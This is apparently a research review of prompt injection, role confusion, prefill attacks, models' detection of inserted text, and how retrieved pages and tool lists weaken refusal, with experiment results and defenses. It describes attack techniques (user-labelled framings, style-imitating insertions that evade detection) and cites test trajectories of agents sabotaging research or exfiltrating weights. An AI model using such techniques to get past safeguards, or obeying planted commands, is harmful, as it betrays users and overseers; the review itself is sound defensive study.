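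However, the controls with absurd reasons and rewritten style used harmful requests in chat, so they do not rule out persuasion in the agent task. A backup procedure is a more believable reason for sending a file than a green shirt is for making drugs, and some agents may have been persuaded by it.

Role confusion can also occur without an attack. In a longer account of the work from June 2026, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and treats it as a real instruction in a later turn. An agent that needs permission for serious actions could then mistake its own text for the user's approval. The account gives examples but no rate, so it is unclear how common this is.

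### Planted commands without forged reasoning

Most prompt injections contain only a command. If role confusion explains them too, a command should succeed more often when the model registers it as the user's text. Ye and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B by framing one command in 212 ways. Some framings labeled the command as coming from the user, and others labeled it as coming from a tool. In each of 1,000 attempts, they hid the framed command in one of ten encyclopedia pages.

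Success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that named the user made up 24% of all framings but all of the top 5% by user score, so the labels clearly affected the scores. A model can therefore give weight to a claim about who is speaking, even though anyone can write such a claim.

The labels might have made the command more effective for some other reason, with the user score rising alongside. To check, the researchers fitted an equation that includes both:

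log(odds of success) = −2.16 + 6.01 × *U* + 0.84 (if the framing names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool),

where *U* is the user score between 0 and 1. For a framing that names the assistant instead, the equation gives a success rate of 17% when *U* is 0.1 and 41% when *U* is 0.3. The score still predicts success among framings that name the same role, which counts against the idea that it merely records the label.

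This is still a correlation across different texts. A framing could raise both a command's user score and its success by making the command more prominent. A stronger test would change the internal role signal directly without changing the words, much as Kwon did with the harm signal. GPT-OSS-20B was also the only one of the six models that ordinary injections often fooled, so the range from 2% to 70% is weak evidence of how much the results would vary for a more resistant model.

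### Success rates on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since trained against such attacks. Ye and colleagues wrote that by June 2026 leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, in which case the models would still confuse roles.

How well a model resists planted commands depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The same account cites tests in which skilled people who adapted their attacks got through to leading models from late 2025 almost every time, although those models had near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. It also cites a May 2026 test in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that, by Anthropic's own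 account, persistent attackers got past the company's defenses more than half the time.

Later models do much better on at least one demanding benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios involving coding, other tools and control of a computer screen. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

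| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when controlling a computer screen, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for other tools.

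When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the test's runs, including about half of the coding runs. These handoffs don't seem to explain the low attack success rates, since attacks succeeded in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and 1 of the 1,653 that it passed on. The Claude models ran without the protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products.

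The more serious limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan's competitors had developed them against other models, and Anthropic left out of its comparison any model the competitors had targeted, because such models tend to do worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the table measures how well attacks transfer to a new model. A determined attacker would develop an attack for the target model. Even a low success rate can matter at scale. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, that email would hijack about one agent on average.

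Other releases from the same autumn show a similar trend. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some conditions.

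In tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused openly malicious requests in coding and computer tasks less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A model can therefore get better at ignoring planted commands while refusing fewer harmful requests from its user. The falling injection rates are progress against planted commands, but they are not evidence that suppressed behavior has become harder to bring back.

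### What the defenses would have to change

A model that misidentifies the role of a piece of text can apply the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still obey instructions in a web page. Ye and colleagues argue that current training works mostly by teaching models to recognize known attacks. Models resist the attacks in fixed benchmarks better than those of skilled human attackers, which fits this view, although people may also find weaknesses unrelated to roles.

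If role confusion is the cause, hierarchy training would need many examples in which the style and the tag disagree, so that only the tag predicts the right response. Some of these examples should be harmless, such as a forwarded email full of requests. Developers would also need to check the result inside the model, because a higher benchmark score, like the one Guo and colleagues obtained with IH-Challenge, could come from either better recognition of roles or familiarity with more attacks. After successful training, a user's message under a tool tag should have a user score near zero. In the four open-weight models, the score was 76% to 88%.

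A model taught to suspect anything that sounds like reasoning will also suspect its own reasoning if it cannot tell it from a forgery. Ye and colleagues warn that the model would then spend effort checking its own conclusions, and that its written reasoning would become a less reliable predictor of what it does next. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse its real user.

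Another approach is to mark outside text more strongly. Some developers label it in the prompt, and some researchers add a role signal to the internal representation of every token. Plain labels have some effect, as planted commands in the 1,000-attempt experiment succeeded less often when the framing named a tool. But an attacker can write a competing label. A mark that outsiders cannot imitate would be safer, though under role confusion it would also have to influence the model more than the text's style does.

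According to Anthropic, classifiers in many of its products inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the default mode of its coding agent, a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Ye and colleagues suggest that role probes could help inspect tool results by flagging text whose measured role differs from its tag. But in their own data, harmless conversations under a tool tag also had high user scores, so a detector that relied on the mismatch alone would flag many ordinary emails. The check on tool calls depends less on how the agent perceives roles, provided that the classifier compares the action with what the user asked for and ignores the agent's own justification, which may repeat the forged one.

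Systems that separate reading outside text from deciding what to do rely least on the model's ability to tell who wrote the text. In the library example, one model would see only the user's request and write a fixed plan: fetch the pages, find the branches that open on Sundays, and send the list to Maria. A second model with no access to tools would read the pages, and ordinary software would carry out the plan. A command hidden in a page could not change the recipient, even if it sounded like the user.

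In this design, the software should let the reading model pass only restricted values back to the planning model, such as names from a known list of branches, because free text can carry the same misleading style and cause role confusion again. This restriction is easy to apply to opening hours but much harder to apply to a task like "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the untrusted text has to influence the plan. The separation also protects actions better than content, since a page that misleads the reading model can still put the wrong branches on Maria's list.

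## Whether models notice and resist words they did not write

A model that could tell inserted text from its own writing could treat a forced opening as someone else's words and give the reply it would have given anyway. This is a serious objection to the argument about resurfacing, because the fact that forced openings work on many models does not show that they would work on a more capable one.

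The objection combines two abilities that researchers can measure separately. *Prefill detection* means saying correctly, when asked, that someone inserted or edited text in the model's turn. *Prefill resistance* means moving from the inserted text back to the model's usual answer, whether or not the model comments on where the text came from. The objection works only if detection leads to resistance. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same replies in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*.

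### Either-or questions with nothing at stake

Wang and colleagues asked about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, because harmful or political text would have made the results hard to interpret. If a model's turn opens with an inserted plan for fraud and the model then backs out, it may have recognized the insertion, or it may just be refusing to help with fraud. Similarly, a model could reject an inserted political opinion just by reasoning about what an assistant like itself is supposed to say.

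GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 1,527. GPT-5 also worded each question in seven ways. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions that it answered the same way all seven times, so that wording alone would be unlikely to explain a later change of answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences, and seven other models had enough to be included.

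The researchers then put text arguing for one of the options into the model's turn. The text was either a passage of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the first 15 to 30 words of the answer, or a complete answer in an earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice. Some texts opposed the model's usual preference, and others supported it as a comparison.

A reply counted as resistance if GPT-5 judged that the model had not settled on the option the inserted text favored. The detection test was a follow-up message explaining that someone might have inserted text and instructing the model to answer immediately with "me" or "not me".

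Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the texts that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and it never flagged a conversation that nobody had altered. Wang and colleagues combine these two results in a score called *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of altered conversations flagged + share of unaltered conversations not flagged).

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, because it is right about every unaltered conversation and wrong about every altered one. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% and raised no false alarms, which means it caught about 35% of the insertions. It returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases.

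The detection rates are probably underestimates. Opus 4.5 did much better when the researchers let it reason before answering or described the attack in detail, and it detected 95% of altered reasoning under the strongest prompting. It did worse when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. Half of the eight models flagged almost nothing under the standard question.

### Why detection and resistance come apart

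Balanced accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all models, positions and directions, with a correlation of 0.08. Opus 4.5 showed both kinds of mismatch, with high accuracy but low resistance in some cases and the reverse in others.

| Where the opposing text was | Flagged | Flagged but followed anyway | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
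| Start of the answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 usually went along with text inserted at the start of its answer, even when it later flagged that text. It seldom flagged text inserted in an earlier turn, but often changed its answer back. The user's new message let it reconsider, much as reinserting the assistant marker does in Any-Depth Alignment.

To find out what detection and resistance each depend on, the researchers had other models reword the inserted texts without changing the position or the arguments. For the three Claude models, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 23, while a position opposed to the model's preference multiplied them by only about 1.7. In all eight models, an opposed position multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, and another model's wording had no consistent effect.

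The second result partly follows from how resistance is measured. When the inserted text supports a model's usual choice, the model can resist only by giving up that choice, so resistance is bound to be rarer. A separate check that avoids this problem found that Opus 4.5 resisted opposing text less often on questions it had answered less consistently, but detected such text about equally often. The link between style and detection also appeared mainly in Claude. For Gemini 3 Flash, foreign wording made no difference, and text that opposed its preference raised the odds of detection by a factor of 3.7.

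Imitating a model's style should make inserted text harder for the model to detect. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted texts five of the model's own replies to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two positions, while its resistance fell by less. When they instead rewrote the texts in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, although DeepSeek V3 still flagged none. These results fit the evidence from role probes that models rely on style to judge who is speaking. They also mean that detection is weakest against an attacker who has studied the target model.

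Timing may be another reason why detection and resistance don't always occur together. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had replied, and a model can work out the answer then without having noticed anything while it was writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found internal evidence for this in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to pick a food and describe it, forced the reply to begin with haggis, and afterward asked it whether someone else had written its opening. It usually answered correctly.

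They then replaced the activations stored for the user's message with those from a prompt that had asked for haggis directly. In four of the five subject areas they tested, the probability that the model would report a forced opening fell below 1%. The replacement worked even after the reply was complete. So when someone asks, the model seems to compare its intended reply with its actual one at that point.

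G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of recognition, which shows in how confidently a model continues a text. They measured this with entropy,

*H* = −Σ P(*v*) × log P(*v*),

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's replies to the same prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference, and neither did chat models with about 2 billion parameters. Forcing a reply onto a topic that the model had not planned also raised its entropy for the rest of the reply.

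This signal and the explicit report appear to use different mechanisms. When the researchers transferred only the part of the change that carried information about surprise and entropy, the model's report stayed the same, but transferring the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore process foreign text differently from its own without being able to report it. Higher entropy makes a forced reply less predictable, which is not the same as resisting it. It may give the model more chances to abandon the reply, but these experiments did not test that.

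### Harmful text and the refusal mechanism

Preferences about gardens are a poor guide to suppressed behavior, so Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with 331 more serious items. In some items, they asked whether the model would say things like "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me", and in others they asked for simple moral judgments. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance.

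So the model rejected most of the objectionable positions without identifying them as inserted. When it pushed back openly, it called the question loaded or described the inserted text as its own overthinking. The objection is partly right about the outcome, because the model did reverse course. But it did so because of what the text argued for, and it might not react the same way to a suppressed behavior it finds less objectionable.

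Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) reach a similar conclusion with actual harmful requests in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They forced the openings of ten open-weight models' replies to 1,085 requests and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the replies in which the forced opening had changed whether they refused.

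The models disowned about three quarters of the replies, but several checks suggest they were mostly reacting to harm rather than recognizing text they had not written. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a forced opening. When the forced opening was harmless, the Qwen models claimed forced and unforced replies as their own about equally often. Gemma models did disown replies with harmless forced openings, so the pattern differs between families.

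Nguyen and colleagues tested the connection with refusal by editing the weights of six models to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. Before the edit, Qwen3-14B claimed its own replies 74 percentage points more often than the forced ones. Afterward, that gap was close to zero, and it was at most 6 points in all six models. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in several models, and did so about as much in Qwen3-14B, so part of the effect may come from general disruption. The two edits differed most clearly in Gemma-3-27B, where removing a random direction left the gap almost unchanged.

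The same researchers then trained nine models to claim their own replies and disown forced ones. The models with at least 8 billion parameters got better at answering the question about intent. But forced openings succeeded more often on most models, by up to 28.6 percentage points. They should have succeeded less often if recognizing an insertion helps a model resist it. Only Llama-3.1-8B consistently became more resistant, and it too got worse when a larger automated judge scored the results.

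This is the most direct evidence against the objection, though it comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from one light form of training. That training taught models to give a particular answer after a harmful reply, but not to stop partway through one. Llama-2 became much more resistant when trained on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, as the section on forced openings describes. Training models to break off harmful answers seems to help more than training them to say who wrote the words.

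### Agent trajectories

In a *misalignment-continuation test*, developers present a record of harmful actions to a model as its own and check whether the model continues to misbehave in its next step. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic trajectories in which an agent misbehaves, for example by sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. They cut each trajectory off before a misaligned step in its last quarter, let the tested model continue, and had another model judge whether the continuation was misaligned.

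Newer models usually did not continue the earlier misbehavior. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of trajectories and Claude Haiku 4.5 in just over 90%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged the misbehavior in under 10% of trajectories. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%.

When the researchers asked who had produced the earlier actions, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the trajectories. The model may have recognized that the text was not its own, or it may deny responsibility for any bad behavior. The result doesn't show which, because the test had no control for false alarms. A proper control would need trajectories in which Opus 4.5 itself had seriously misbehaved, and these are hard to obtain.

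Models can be compared properly on harmless work, because each can produce its own trajectories. Wang and colleagues collected coding tasks, simulated office tasks and ordinary chats from six models and asked each model which ones it had written. With the most basic question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding but only 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats (74%) than on coding (41%). Such large differences between kinds of work suggest that these models lack a stable sense of authorship.

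Part of the variation came from cues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding trajectory as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successful runs.

The test software had also left tags in some messages from GPT-5.2, and human reviewers could not see these tags in their viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it had not written the text. Removing the tags changed its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding, although the coding comparison used only 47 trajectories.

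To remove such differences, the researchers showed 14 models the same 198 conversations, each with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced with text from another source. Opus 4.6 was best at rating which turns were replacements, with an AUC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

For agents, the low rate of unprompted comments matters more than the scores models get when asked, because no one normally interrupts an agent to ask whether it wrote the last few entries in its context. If models explicitly detect text they didn't write mainly when asked, that ability will seldom protect an agent at work.

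All these tests put the foreign text under the model's own tag, but most foreign text in an agent's context arrives as tool outputs. G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the recognition they found behaves when a model's own text alternates with large amounts of outside text. Recognition also cannot help when the text is the model's own, such as a misleading note the agent wrote an hour ago, because the agent would be correct to accept it as its own work.

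### What this means for tests that insert text

Evaluators want to know how a model behaves after it has started to go wrong on its own. Such cases are rare and hard to produce naturally, so evaluators insert text that the model did not write. If the model recognizes the insertion, its good behavior in the test may not carry over to text it accepts as its own.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model continues harmful actions in 5% of the trajectories it takes to be foreign and 40% of those it takes to be its own, and that it recognizes 88% of inserted trajectories as foreign. The evaluator would measure a rate of about 9% (0.88 × 5% + 0.12 × 40%), while the rate relevant to real misbehavior would be 40%.

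No study has shown that the gap is this large for a real model. In the preference benchmark, detection had little connection with resistance, and on the serious items Opus 4.5 resisted strongly while its detection was near chance. Both results suggest that recognition explains only part of the good behavior. But when Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. They also told the model not to let such text steer it, so some of the increase may be obedience. Still, a model that suspects an insertion while it is writing can behave differently.

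To reduce the problem, evaluators can ask the model about authorship after each run and report the runs it accepted as its own separately, although its later answers are an imperfect guide to what influenced it during the run. They can write inserted text in the model's style, which nearly eliminated detection in Opus 4.5. They can also check the raw requests for hidden tags and include the model's own trajectories as controls. The same problem affects experiments in which a strong agent takes over a weaker model's run, because the change of author may affect the strong agent's behavior as much as the content does.

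Newer models have not become steadily more resistant. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model as somewhat more vulnerable to forced text than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 also more readily continued harmful actions that it had supposedly begun on its own initiative, and the UK AI Security Institute found the same in its own tests. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous.

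The figures come from about 2,900 automated investigations, in which another model could insert complete harmful turns written as if by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to these turns as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most other alignment measures.

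A newer model may score higher on susceptibility because it is less inclined to turn back from bad behavior, or because it recognizes insertions less often and so acts more as it would if it had written the text itself. In the second case, the test would have become more accurate while the model's inclination to turn back stayed the same. To tell which explanation is right, evaluators would have to measure detection and resistance on the same trajectories. On recent Claude models, outside researchers can generally do this only with complete inserted turns, not with forced openings.

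## Retrieved documents when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is ordinary text, such as reference articles, news and manuals. It contains no planted commands and doesn't imitate the model's reasoning. If such text can weaken refusal, resurfacing can happen without anyone tampering with documents. A user still has to ask for something harmful, as in all the main experiments below.

Many systems supply documents through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the model's context. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the process as

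reply = G(*i* + *D* + *q*),

where G is the language model, *i* is an instruction, *D* is the set of documents that the search program ranks highest, and *q* is the user's question. Without retrieval, the reply is G(*i′* + *q*). Switching retrieval on therefore changes the instruction as well as adding documents, because the new instruction tells the model to answer from them. In a basic RAG system the software always searches before the model answers, whereas an agent can decide for itself whether to search and receives the results as tool output.

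### Two findings from 2025

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the replies. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe replies markedly more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Some paragraphs might have contained harmful answers, so the researchers had two automated judges check them. For 94.7% of the questions, the judges did not agree that any of the five paragraphs was unsafe. Even with these "safe" documents, most models did worse than with no documents.

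| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | Unsafe replies, safe documents | Unsafe replies, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

A paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, so the safe sets probably included some harmful material. Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the answers were in its documents, which suggests it was bad at using documents at all. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety training, so it rarely refused to begin with, and safe documents did not make it less safe.

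*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, as agents that could search Wikipedia or the open web. On both sets of harmful requests, every model refused less often as an agent. On one set, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 96% to 85% and 89%, respectively.

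A single retrieved document produced most of the change in Llama-3.2-3B, and retrieving more documents or searching more accurately made little further difference. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and answering usually restored some refusals, but on the same set they lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent from 85% to 76%.

Yu and colleagues also write that retrieval agents often behave less safely than models with their refusal training removed. Their figures support this mainly for questions about social bias. On the harmful requests, the models without refusal training usually refused least often, and that version of Qwen refused 6% of the set above.

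Both studies show that refusal rates can fall when a system adds retrieval, but neither isolates the retrieved documents as the cause. An agent with web search also has new instructions and a list of tools, and either could affect refusal by itself.

### Tools without any documents

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that refusals fell sharply even before the model had received any document. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in a chat, but only 3% when the same requests came with a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and a list of tools.

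To find the cause, the researchers took the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless chat requests, and measured how well it separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC was 0.927 in chat, 0.933 after they added the role description, 0.891 after the instructions and 0.740 after the list of tools. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored 0.916, so length explains little of the drop.

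The format of the tool list mattered more than its meaning. Agent software usually describes tools in a structured format with nested fields, and rewriting the list as plain text raised the AUC to 0.885. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Pan and colleagues suggest that models associate this structure with taking action because they see it so often in training on tool use.

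The finding about format may not hold for newer models. In another experiment, models judged whether a request was safe before acting on it. GPT-5.4-mini refused 66.4% of harmful requests when it saw the structured tool list during this check, and 57.4% when it saw plain text. Even so, the drop from 58% to 3% is a good reason to distrust any comparison between a plain chatbot and an agent with search. A fair test has to keep the tools the same and change only the retrieved page.

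### The same page, delivered in different ways

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) comes closer to such a test with a framework called AgentREVEAL. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and stored a copy of each page, so that the text stayed the same however it reached the model. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

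| Condition | How the page reaches the model | What comes last before the reply | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No page | Request | 1.80 |
| Inline | Pasted into the prompt, before the request | Request | 2.47 |
| Agent | Fetched by the model while it answers the request | Page | 2.66 |
| DEFER | Fetched one turn earlier, when the user has asked only for the page | Request | 2.44 |

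The share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the Control condition to 47.1% in the Agent condition. The list of tools alone cannot explain this rise. When Nawal and colleagues kept the tool and the wording of the request but replaced the page with one on a different topic, mean harmfulness was 1.72, slightly lower than with no page. The tools may have mattered less here than in Pan and colleagues' tests because these agents could only fetch pages, whereas many of the tools in Pan and colleagues' tests could carry out the harmful task itself.

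The page's position had a much smaller effect than its content. Pasting a relevant page into the prompt raised harmfulness by 0.67 points, and having the model fetch the page added another 0.19. Moving the fetch to an earlier turn lowered the score by 0.22, leaving about three quarters of the rise over Control.

Nawal and colleagues attribute the benefit of the earlier fetch to *commitment bias*, the idea that a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. They tested whether an extra turn alone would help, using six of the models and the pages that most directly enabled the harmful act. A harmless greeting before the usual Agent prompt lowered the score by 0.10, compared with 0.29 for DEFER. One unrelated question between the page and the harmful request lowered it by a further 0.11, and a second question made almost no difference.

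The order of the text could explain these results equally well. In the Agent condition the page came after the request, while in the other two conditions with a page the request came last. A model may refuse more readily when it has just read the request, whether or not it has already acted on that request. An experimenter could separate the explanations by letting the model fetch the page for a harmful request and then repeating the request before the model answers.

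Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, did something similar with models that read images as well as text. They repeated the user's request and image after the last tool result. This lowered the rate at which models failed to refuse by 7.6% on average, even though the models had already acted on the request by calling tools. This suggests that the order of the context accounts for at least part of what looks like commitment.

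These pages kept most of their effect when a new user message and assistant turn followed them, so in either case a retrieved page doesn't behave much like a forced opening.

### Pages that warn against the act

AgentREVEAL also grades each page by its stance, from pages that oppose the harmful act to pages that directly enable it. In the Agent condition, mean harmfulness was 2.91 with enabling pages. With opposing pages, which included safety warnings and counterarguments, it was 2.25, still higher than the 1.80 with no page. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote one after reading advice on how to respond to bomb threats.

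This is hard to explain as ordinary continuation, because a model would most naturally continue a warning with more warning. Nawal and colleagues propose that a page about a harmful subject activates related knowledge in the model, whatever the page's attitude to it. Opposing pages on unrelated subjects gave a mean of only 1.70, which fits this account.

The wording of the request may also have contributed. Every request with a relevant page included an instruction to answer "based on" that content, which could turn a question about harm into a routine summary task. The Control request had no such phrase. The phrase was not sufficient, because the requests with unrelated pages also contained it. But a model given an unrelated page can truthfully reply that the page doesn't help, and the scoring scale has no separate category for such replies.

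In one variation, six models fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request without any mention of the article. Their mean score was about 1.7, so fetching and reading an arbitrary page is not enough to weaken refusal. No experiment paired a relevant page with a request that didn't mention it, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the page and how much from being told to use it.

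### Documents with and without the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found less support for the idea that a related page is enough. Working from drafts by a Claude model, they wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, related documents that lacked it, and random documents on harmless subjects.

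Three automated judges rated the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. All five models gave the most harmful replies when a document contained the answer. With related documents that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to about their original level or below. Phi-4 was slightly above its original level, which was very low, and Qwen2.5-7B was clearly above its own. The models behaved most safely with random documents.

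The researchers separately measured how often each model gave the correct harmful answer:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents without it | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
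| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The prompt told the models to answer using only the documents, and they often declined because the random documents lacked the information. The fall in the last column therefore doesn't mean that random documents made the models more careful. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one question about causing fatal accidents because the request was harmful. Given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. A plain refusal rate would count both replies as equally safe.

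Related documents can hide resurfacing in the same way, because a model willing to help may still report that the answer is missing from them. Qwen sometimes reported this and still answered. In one example, it said the documents did not contain the information and then gave harmful guidance, although it had refused the same question without documents.

### Why the studies disagree

An instruction to use only the documents gives a model a reason to decline that is unrelated to safety, which may partly explain the lower rates in RAG-Safety-Bench. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because An and colleagues used a similar instruction and still found more unsafe replies. Their results hardly changed when they also allowed the models to use their own knowledge.

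The kind of request probably matters too, because a related page rarely supplies a missing fact but can provide plenty of material for a piece of writing. RAG-Safety-Bench covers requests for particular facts and excludes requests to write harmful content, while AgentREVEAL includes requests to write misinformation and threats.

The studies also set different standards for a harmless document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used an automated check to make sure their related documents did not contain the answer. An and colleagues' judges looked for unsafe text, but that check can miss material that becomes harmful only when the model adapts it. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit.

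The choice of models explains much of the remaining difference. Half of the models in AgentREVEAL belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which also stood out in RAG-Safety-Bench. Opposing pages raised harmfulness by an average of 0.70 points in the four Qwen models and 0.20 in the other four. Both studies found a strong effect in Qwen and a weak or inconsistent one elsewhere, so they agree more than their headline results suggest.

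The judges add some uncertainty. Agreement between pairs of judges in RAG-Safety-Bench ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. AgentREVEAL's five-point scale gives a middle score to a reply that engages with a harmful request without saying anything plainly harmful. A yes-or-no judge might call the same reply safe, so AgentREVEAL's mean harmfulness can rise without any change in the other study's measure.

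### Repeating the page or adding to it

Resurfacing occurs only when a model adds harmful content of its own that it would otherwise have withheld. Copying a harmful passage from a page can be a serious failure, but it only repeats what the page already contains.

When a document contained the answer, Ministral's rate of correct harmful answers rose from 26.0% to 90.7%. Most of this increase probably comes from the model repeating or summarizing the document. An and colleagues found that models given safe documents sometimes adapted the text to a harmful purpose and sometimes added facts of their own, even though they were told to use only the documents. The researchers give examples but do not report how often each happened.

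Nawal and colleagues traced the source of the harmful content in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using 100 requests for each. An opposing page raised the harmfulness score for 26 requests with the 7B model and 28 with the 14B model. In those cases, the pages averaged about 2 on the harmfulness scale, while the replies averaged more than 4. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the replies did not appear on the page. This alone is weak evidence, because a paraphrase would also contain new sequences.

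The researchers then removed the models' tendency to refuse and asked for the same content without the page. They compared vocabularies with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The larger model's reply after reading the page scored 0.344 against its unrestricted answer and 0.137 against the page. This fits the idea that the model was drawing on its own knowledge, but the comparison used only 11 cases, and two answers to the same request tend to share words anyway.

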